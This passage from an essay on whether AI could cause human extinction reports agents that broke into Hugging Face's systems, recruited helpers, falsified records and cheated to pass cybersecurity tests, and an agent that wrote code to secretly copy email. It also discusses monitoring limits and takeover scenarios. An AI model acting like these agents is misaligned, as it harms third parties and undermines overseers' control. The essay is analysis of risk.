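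If this account is accurate, it weakens the excuse that such agents think they are in a simulation. The experiment is weak evidence of independent ambition, because the agents were following an order never to stop. It is better evidence of what happens when a very persistent system receives a foolish instruction. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

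### Faults found before release

On 28 September OpenAI stopped the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour. This costly decision shows that internal testing can find a problem and that managers will sometimes act on it. It also shows that one of the world's best-funded developers had trained a flagship model that would not reliably stay within its permissions. By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. So quick a release could mean that the fault was easy to correct or that OpenAI accepted more of the risk.

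OpenAI had met a similar problem earlier in the year with a model trained for very long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared when staff used the model internally and that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to design new tests and improve the model's alignment. Developers fix most faults this way, and the method worked here because the model did its harm in small, visible steps. OpenAI also observed that the persistence that lets a model solve hard problems gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. That supports the earlier argument that companies will train for persistence because long tasks require it.

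Smaller incidents have continued. In September OpenAI disclosed six more under a new reporting scheme, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that this arose from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. If so, it is a small example of safety training causing a new fault.

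Nobody has a reliable count of these incidents. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against them, has listed 59 from various developers between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging at least 80 incidents at that company alone, but no court has tested the allegations. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. That reply may help OpenAI in court, but it also makes the second premise more plausible, because it implies that nobody knows how to avoid the problem.

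### What a "low" rating rests on

Despite these incidents, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. It gave its reasons in its August 2026 *Risk Report* and reaffirmed the rating in September, in the *System Card* (2026) that it published with Claude Opus 5.5 to describe the model's abilities and faults.

Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to be very good at acting secretly and that their known faults would do little harm. It also thinks a model is very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed fault that affects its behaviour everywhere. To support this, it cites its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. Finally, it argues that its monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned.

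That last layer is weakest in the worst case, when a fault is pervasive and nobody has noticed it. Anthropic says only that a catastrophe from such a fault is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", so the word "low" can cover quite a wide range. Suppose that "very unlikely" means a 3 per cent chance of such a fault, that a model with the fault would certainly attempt something catastrophic, and that safeguards would stop it 60 per cent of the time. The chance of catastrophe from this source would be 0.03 × 0.4, or 1.2 per cent. Few other industries would describe 1 per cent as low, though the true figure could be far lower because most such models would probably not attempt a catastrophe.

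Anthropic lists the main ways in which it could be wrong. The models might be better at acting secretly than it believes, or might recognise tests more often. Some faults might appear only in circumstances that are hard to find, and abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Yudkowsky predicts something very close to this last possibility, and he does not claim that a system at the present level will kill everyone, so a low rating for today's models hardly counts against his argument.

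Outside checks have been limited. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have prevented the review's publication, though it removed nothing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Anthropic's November model is still low, but he thinks such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes", since the company collects a lot of data and then makes a judgement. He rejects another judgement in the model's system card, about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, because METR had just estimated that the pace had nearly doubled.

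The companies accept part of this criticism. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic as writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", where an "eval" is a test of a model's behaviour. OpenAI also acknowledged on 3 December that fixed tests cover only known risks and that models can learn to recognise the tests. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports OpenAI's finding that models which reasoned more about how they were being assessed heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. This is mildly encouraging, because models that behaved well only when assessed should have heeded warnings more often in the tests.

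### Looking inside the network

Reading a model's goals directly from its network would avoid many of the problems with tests. As a network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to recognisable ideas or traits.

In work cited by *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, researchers studying emergent misalignment found patterns that correspond to a kind of character, or persona, and established that these patterns help cause the misbehaviour. Artificially weakening such a pattern should therefore make the model behave better, and strengthening it should make the model behave worse. A developer might monitor the pattern as a warning sign, or suppress it during training.

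Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations on a set of questions before training it on harmful examples. The activations helped to predict which questions the model would answer badly afterwards, which suggests that researchers might be able to anticipate such failures. They also compared the internal changes that the training caused on the training examples with those it caused on the unrelated test questions. The changes overlapped to a moderate or high degree, which fits the idea that a single change in the model's character explains both.

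These results weaken the claim that networks are too opaque for anyone to find out why they misbehave. But in each case the researchers had created the fault themselves, so they knew which behaviour to look for and could compare the model before and after the harmful training. A developer worried about an unknown goal in a new model has no such comparison, and failing to find a pattern doesn't prove that the goal is absent. The investigators at OpenAI had to rely mostly on what the agents wrote, which may leave out some causes of their behaviour.

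Developers are starting to try these methods on models in training. OpenAI has agreed to let Goodfire, an interpretability company, analyse its models during training and publish what it finds, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Accident or warning?

OpenAI describes its agents' actions as unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". There is a good case for this reading. The agents had been told to hack, many had been given impossible exercises, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards. Nearly everything they did had some connection to passing a test. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some waited or told the others that their credentials no longer worked. By then the attack had largely collapsed because the leading agents' runs had ended, and those agents had made no apparent attempt to prolong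 their runs. On this view, the remedies are familiar, such as solvable tests, secure computers and scoring that does not reward cheating.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and leading advocate of AI safety, sees the same events as a "significant loss of control". In a speech reported in the Hindustan Times article *'Significant loss of control'*, he said that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure and warned that something similar could happen in financial markets. He asked AI developers, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?"

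The strongest point in favour of Russell's reading is that the argument for danger does not require hostility. If agents will commit crimes, recruit hundreds of helpers and falsify records for a test score, their lack of ill will towards Hugging Face is little comfort. Their aims also outlasted individual runs to some extent, because agents that were running out of time passed their notes to others that could continue the work. They were careless about hiding from people, but a more capable system might hide more carefully.

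On either reading, the record doesn't show how far the agents would have gone. An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test may still refuse to hurt anyone, as the veto of the email suggests, or it may hurt someone if given a stronger reason. OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the inquiry would not cover this question or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had argued that a full investigation of any such incident should cover both and could take weeks or months.

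The answers would help to show whether particular scoring errors taught the agents to cheat, or whether any training that rewards persistence tends to produce agents that treat rules as obstacles. Developers can correct scoring errors and check whether the cheating stops, but if the cause is more general, the problem will grow as companies set their systems longer tasks. In November OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research examine whether its models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this.

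## Could a system outside human control kill everyone?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were outside their makers' control for days, but they did not gain power over anyone, and nobody died. The fourth premise is that a far more capable system would win a conflict with people. Even if it won, it would not necessarily kill everyone, since conquerors seldom do. Several other things would also have to go wrong for humans to go extinct.

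### From escape to rule to extinction

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, and argue that evidence for one does not establish another. Even a collapse that lasted centuries would not be irreversible if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

A system that escapes control may simply finish its task, or people may find it and shut it down. To rule people, it would have to keep running while they tried to stop it, gain access to resources outside computers, such as money, factories and armed forces, and keep that access against opposition. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system can excel at mathematics and still have little influence outside the setting where people use it.

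A system that has taken control must meet three more conditions to cause human extinction. It must be able to manage without people, it must either aim to kill them or give their survival too little weight to avoid killing them, and it must reach everyone. Killing 99.9 per cent of the world's population would still leave about 8 million people alive.

Killing everyone would be easier for a system that had already taken power. Taking power by force can require relatively few deaths. In May 1940 most Dutch forces surrendered after German bombers killed roughly 1,150 people in Rotterdam, in a country of nearly 9 million, and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht too. Once in power, a system would not need to kill everyone in a single attack, because it could do so over decades.

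Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate how likely any of this is. Their analysis is useful against arguments that go straight from "very intelligent" to "everyone dies". But demanding a separate case for every step can make a real danger seem smaller than it is, because people may be unable to predict how a more capable opponent would carry out each step.

### Two stories of extinction

The best-known full accounts of how an AI could kill everyone are stories. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable hides its aims from its developers, gets copies of itself onto other computers, and acquires money and human helpers. It then releases a disease. The survivors need AI to treat the sick and replace lost workers, so they give it more computers and robots. Once its machines can run without people, its industry makes the Earth uninhabitable.

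In one ending of *AI 2027*, American leaders keep trusting a misaligned system because they fear falling behind China. The American and Chinese systems secretly make a deal, while people build a huge robot economy for them. In 2030 the AI decides that people are in its way and kills them with a biological weapon. In both stories, people willingly give the AI much of the industry it needs to replace them.

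Critics object that each story relies on convenient assumptions, including the unsuspected plague that Kraus found implausible. *AI 2027* requires robots to spread through the economy within a few years and rival AI systems to trust each other more than the governments that own them trust each other. If a story has six uncertain steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all six succeed is only 26 per cent.

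Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence would win, but not how. If it had three independent plans, each with a 26 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 60 per cent. But the plans would not be fully independent, because all three might depend on staying hidden, and one failed attempt could alert people to the others. The stories therefore show how the premises could fit together, but they are weak evidence that the premises are true.

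### RAND's search for an extinction threat

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

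They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

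The team judged that an engineered pandemic could plausibly cause extinction but would be hard to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not rule out this scenario as an extinction risk, but could not determine whether it was a likely one.

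Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but the team found that much stronger greenhouse gases could in theory leave none. They called this a true extinction threat that might refute their hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would contribute to it.

In all three scenarios, an AI would need to meet four conditions:

- It would have to have the objective of causing extinction.
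- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing.
- It would have to keep operating after the people who maintained it were gone.

Vermeer and his colleagues found enormous obstacles to an AI killing everyone but could not show that those obstacles would stop every possible system, so they neither affirmed nor dismissed the danger. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without intending to.

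The study is most reassuring about a sudden attack that uses one method. It acknowledges that a capable enemy might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. It also covers only threats that people already understand, which is a reasonable way to do research but can't settle what a system with better science might do.

The first condition may also be unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares fear an AI that kills people as a side effect, much as a builder destroys an ants' nest. Suppose machines ran on a source such as nuclear fusion and doubled their energy use every year, starting from the roughly 20 trillion watts that people use now. In less than 13 years, their waste heat would equal the roughly 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight that the Earth absorbs. A planet's absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it sheds,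 so doubling the heat would raise the temperature by about 19 per cent, which is more than 50°C for the Earth's average surface temperature. Warming on that scale would kill people even if no AI wanted them dead, though industry might never grow that fast.

### Machines that still need people

RAND's fourth condition is the strongest reason to think that today's systems could not cause extinction. These systems rely on people to make their chips, repair the buildings that house them and keep their electricity flowing. The RAND team, quoted in The Sociable, judged that if enough people died, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

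Without people, a system would need its own power supply sooner than its own chip production. A power cut could stop all its chips at once, but if a tenth of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would still have more than half after six years. A system with its own power supply and a few thousand robots might therefore survive for years without being able to make a new chip. Chip production involves thousands of specialised suppliers, and nobody knows how small a machine economy could be and still reproduce itself.

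A system that understood that it depended on people would have a reason to keep at least the ones it needed alive until machines could replace them. It could still take power before then by paying, deceiving or threatening people, as human rulers do. Workers such as power-station staff would have some leverage because they could refuse to work, but only if they realised what was happening and acted together. A less careful system might start a disaster that destroyed it along with its victims.

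This protection will weaken as robots improve. A RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". The paper also predicts that robots will do more good than harm in most settings, and says existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. A robot that can carry boxes is also very far from being able to rebuild a chip factory. For judging the risk of extinction, progress towards factories that maintain and reproduce themselves may matter as much as progress in intelligence, and it would be easier to see than a change in a system's goals.

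### Would it leave people alone?

A system that no longer needed people would still not kill them without a reason. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives two reasons that an AI truly indifferent to people might have. Like the π machine, it could use their materials and energy for other things. It might also want to stop them from building a competing superintelligence, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this.

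Christiano answers the first point by arguing that an AI would gain very little from killing people. He guesses that it would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, since nearly all the available matter and energy lies beyond the Earth. Keeping the Earth habitable might also slow the AI's expansion, but he guesses the delay would be about a month rather than a year. A month is about one part in 120 billion of a project lasting ten billion years. Very slight concern for people would be enough to make an AI accept such small losses.

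Yudkowsky replies that people don't give something away just because they could easily spare it. He compares asking a superintelligence to leave us the tiny share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for about $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but he won't send the money. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an indifferent system would have no reason to give up even a tiny share of its resources.

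They are right about a system that is completely indifferent. But the comparison with Arnault leaves out that people's lives depend on the money. Most people who would refuse a stranger $77 would not kill him to get it, because they care about him slightly. Christiano thinks AI systems might have a similar concern for people, as people have for animals. The disagreement is mainly about whether training would leave an otherwise misaligned system with any concern for people, and whether it would be the right kind. The wrong kind could still allow harm, as when people who are fond of dogs breed them into shapes that make it hard for them to breathe.

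Soares's point about rivals is harder to answer by counting resources. Suppose that people left to themselves had a one-in-a-million chance of building a rival that took half of everything. The system's expected loss would be one part in two million, 500 times as large as one part in a billion. A system that cared slightly about people might still kill them to avoid that risk. But if it already controlled the world's chip factories and had robots everywhere, it could probably stop people from building a rival without killing them, and watching them would take few of its resources. The danger to people would be greatest during the struggle for control, when they could still threaten the system.

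Christiano thinks the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people is closer to 50 per cent than 99. He sees a risk partly because AI systems racing to expand might wreck the human habitat, and partly because they might have preferences about people that are incompatible with human survival.

### What trade could protect

People might also survive because they were useful to AI systems. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems basic legal rights, including rights to own property and make contracts. They argue that people and a misaligned system currently each have a reason to strike first, because people may switch off or retrain the system and it can prevent that by disempowering them. If each side could rely on the other to keep its agreements, both might gain more from continued trade than from conflict.

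The economic idea behind this is comparative advantage, which explains why a person can trade profitably even with someone who is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 programs or make 10 repairs, while a person can write one program or make one repair. The machine gives up 10 programs for each repair it makes itself. If it instead gives a person 5 programs for each repair, it gives up only half as much, and the person gets five times what they could have written in the same time.

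But this calculation only compares trading with leaving each other alone. It leaves out what the stronger side could gain by killing the weaker one and taking its property. If the land and energy that support one person could run a second machine, the AI could have ten repairs an hour instead of one. European colonists took Native Americans' land despite trading extensively with them.

Trade would therefore protect people best while machines still depended on them. Giving an AI system legal rights might make that period safer, because the system would have something to lose. Those rights would protect people less once the system could replace human workers for less than it cost to keep them alive, unless it had other reasons to respect the law. For example, several AI systems might enforce property rights to protect their own property, but they could also agree to exclude people.

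### Losing power without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could hand over control of their future piece by piece, without any AI system planning a takeover. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot work without people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

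If AI could do all of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose to those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. Each safeguard could also weaken another. A government that taxed AI companies to support unemployed people, for instance, would protect them from poverty but make them dependent on a state that no longer needed their work.

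The early stages might look like success. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task. People could stay rich for a long time while their influence disappeared, which the team calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet even their basic needs in an apparently wealthy economy.

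Whether people could afford to survive depends largely on the price of scarce necessities. Suppose the economy grows 10,000-fold while people's share of income falls from 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Their income is then ten times what it was. If food prices stay the same, they are much better off. But if AI companies bid for farmland and its rent also rises 10,000-fold, people can afford only a thousandth of the land they used to rent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, from lost jobs to people who cannot afford what they need to survive.

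In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. They include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that slows it. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so the prospect of losing their jobs or power could provoke political conflict long before AI could replace them. The resignations, open letters and proposed ban of 2026 support this. Jedlička claims only that resistance would make many other futures possible, not that it would always succeed.

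Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to become harder because AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse to act against a crowd. Timing is therefore crucial, because a general strike loses almost all its power once the economy no longer needs workers. The public became alarmed in 2026, early enough to use that power, but nobody knows whether people will keep using it while AI makes many of them richer.

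Gradual disempowerment can happen without killing anyone. Kulveit and colleagues say it "could plausibly lead to human extinction", but their argument is much stronger for humans losing influence than for humans dying out. If AI systems kept obeying their owners, the owners would survive, and they could feed everyone else for a tiny fraction of their wealth. If they refused, the result could be a catastrophe for most people, but not extinction. Extinction by this route would not require an attack, but the owners too would have to lose control, and the systems that replaced them would have to pursue goals that left people too little to live on.

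Sienicki and Sienicki's accounting keeps this route separate from sudden disasters:

*p* = *p*₁(1 − *Q*) + *p*₂

Here *p* is the total chance of an existential outcome, *p*₁ is the chance that AI contributes to a civilisation-scale catastrophe, *Q* is the chance that humanity then avoids every permanent loss, and *p*₂ is the chance of a permanent loss without such a catastrophe. If *p*₁ were 10 per cent, *Q* 90 per cent and *p*₂ 4 per cent, the total would be 5 per cent, and four fifths of it would come from futures without such a catastrophe. People would still be alive in many of those futures, so it could be badly wrong to read the 5 per cent as the chance of being killed.

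## What probabilities have been given, and by whom?

The most widely quoted estimates combine human extinction and permanent disempowerment into a single probability. People often call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom", though many who give a figure leave out the date or their definition of doom. Published figures range from far below 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

### AI researchers

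The largest surveys come from Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, which invites people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 round, in which 1,321 researchers gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, according to the psychologist Julian Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

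Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how newspapers reduced the survey results to a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That summary leaves out disempowerment and makes 5 per cent look like a shared opinion.

The answers also varied with the wording of the question. IFLScience quotes the paper as saying that the share of respondents who gave a chance above 10 per cent ranged from 41.2 to 51.4 per cent across the different wordings. The median was 5 per cent for the general question but 10 per cent for a version that covered only disasters resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause extinction or disempowerment, so those outcomes can't be more likely by that route than by all routes combined. The narrower question probably drew higher answers because it gave people a specific disaster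 to imagine. A version limited to the next hundred years also had a median of 5 per cent, so either the respondents expected any disaster to come within a century or they paid little attention to the date.

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian account, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent for the general question. The political commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1, 10 and 25 per cent. Portfolio's other figures fit these closely: 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

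The median had doubled in a year, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points, so opinion had moved much less than the median suggests. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can double the median. If the share answering 10 per cent or more rises from 49 to 51 per cent, and the rest answer 5 per cent or less, the median jumps from 5 to 10 per cent.

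Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people whom AI Impacts invited replied, and it kept 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. People who worry about AI may be more likely to reply. If those who replied average 18 per cent and those who didn't would have averaged 5, the average for everyone invited would be about 6 per cent. AI Impacts says its sample probably also contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because they now publish less in the places from which it draws names.

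A researcher who gives 10 per cent may still worry more about other risks than about extinction. In the same survey, 83 per cent said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46 per cent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. The December 2024 respondents were also divided on whether development should slow down. About a third preferred a faster pace for the next five years, a third a slower one, and most of the rest the current one.

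### Superforecasters and experts

AI researchers know the technology, but few have any record as forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought AI experts together with superforecasters, people whose forecasts on short-range questions had been measured and found unusually accurate. From June to October, the 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament discussed their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons. On questions about distant dates, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

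In their account of the results, Rose Hadshar and the institute give medians for two outcomes. The first is extinction caused by AI, which the tournament defined as AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median probability of this by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among 88 superforecasters and 3 per cent among 29 AI experts. The second is a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, for which the superforecasters' median was 2.13 per cent and the experts' was 12 per cent. Individual forecasts differed far more than the group medians. Seven people put the probability of extinction at exactly zero, and among the rest, the middle 90 per cent of forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

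The groups disagreed partly because they expected AGI at different times. In a follow-up survey, the organisers told participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who took part, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent, so the experts' figure fell from nearly nine times the superforecasters' to six times. When the organisers extended the date to 2200, the medians were 3 and 7 per cent. The superforecasters therefore seem to have thought that extinction was less likely and would take longer. This reading is tentative because only 23 experts answered and the organisers did not specify in the follow-up question that AI had to be the cause.

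In their written reasons, participants also disagreed about whether AI could kill everyone at all. Sceptics argued that remote communities would be hard to reach, as RAND's researchers later did, and those who thought it could replied that one success might be enough. Although their probabilities were low, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among threats to human survival. They stopped updating their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

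The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. Panel members estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of people within a five-year period. They considered two scenarios for progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI would be no more than a capable assistant. With rapid progress, it would match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of the catastrophe at 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress.

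Even the figure for rapid progress is lower than the 12 per cent that AI experts gave for nearly the same outcome in 2022. But the institute questioned different people, and the choice of panel can evidently affect an estimate as much as events between surveys, so the lower figure does not show that four years of progress reassured the experts.

The 2026 panel also forecast much smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters' median probability for such an event by 2050 was 70 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the experts and 35 per cent for the public. So superforecasters do not dismiss danger from AI, though those in the tournament doubted much more than the experts did that the harm would reach most of humanity.

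### People who work on the danger

People with careers in AI safety give higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in this field, surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to publish their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and the mean was 34 per cent. Individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent.

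The question did not mention AI. One respondent attributed most of their figure to indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Another put extinction below 10 per cent but thought disempowerment much more likely. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared beliefs, then circulated essays promoting some of those beliefs before taking the poll. The organisers thought many people had answered before reading the essays, but agreed that a meeting about threats to human survival attracts people who already take such threats seriously.

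Evan Hubinger's estimate, the best-known individual figure of 2026, was more than 10 per cent within a decade. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes the period to "this decade", which leaves about four years instead of ten.

Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10 per cent risk within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He had previously put the risk at 10 per cent within twenty years. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

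Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss but gave no date, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 per cent, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade acknowledges that the twelve are not a representative sample. It found them through its own contacts, many work on safety teams, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

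*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) also lists estimates of about 20 per cent from Elon Musk, 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei and 99.99 per cent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Lists like this, and averages of stated p(doom)s, leave out some of the most firmly held opinions on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a number, and Yudkowsky also avoids percentages, though his book's title leaves little doubt about his view.

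### Estimates from AI systems

Some forecasts now come from AI systems. The economist Tim Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters. Its AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 8.5 per cent by 2050.

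Those figures are close to the human forecasts. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a probability of between 1 and 5 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2050, depending on the pace of progress. Harford sees an advantage in also forecasting smaller losses, because people can observe whether they happen. He is less sure that comparing p(doom) estimates helps anyone decide what to do, and suspects it may be a way to avoid discussing that decision.

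In November 2026 Kauk put AI Impacts' general question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The human researchers' answers had varied five times as much. In 88 per cent of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

The models probably agree because they are repeating what people have written, so their answers should not be counted as 241 independent opinions. The question comes from a famous survey, and the training data may have included both the question and the published answers. About 18 per cent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate, as one would expect if it was repeating a familiar figure.

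The models' answers of around 10 per cent are unlikely to come from one survey alone. The 2023 survey had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2, and AI Impacts published its later median of 10 after developers had released most of these models. Ten per cent may be the figure that appears most often in discussions of the subject. Training intended to make models give moderate answers could also have made their answers more alike.

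The typical estimate rose from 7.0 per cent for the cheapest models to 13.2 per cent for the most expensive, which are usually more capable. Simply repeating published estimates would not explain this rise. Kauk considers whether better models draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but the data do not show this. More capable models may just have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk. He proposes removing published estimates from the training data to see whether the answers change.

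### Why they do not fit on one scale

The main group estimates, with the question that each group answered, are as follows.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Date and condition | Estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Middle 90%: 0–70% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Same | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Middle half: 1–25% |
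| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | Median 0.38% | With the experts, middle 90%: about 0.0001–37% |
| 29 AI experts | 2022 | Same | By 2100 | Median 3% | As above |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow or rapid | Median 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) | – |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% | Middle half: 14–50% |
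| AI forecasters | 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | By 2050 | Under 5% | – |
| 241 language models | November 2026 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 10.0% | Middle 90%: 3.5–15.8% |

A probability can depend more on the outcome being forecast than on who is forecasting it. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts put the probability of a catastrophe at four times that of extinction. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together these estimates imply about a 9 per cent chance of extinction, so a list of p(doom)s could include Shlegeris at either 35 or 9 per cent.

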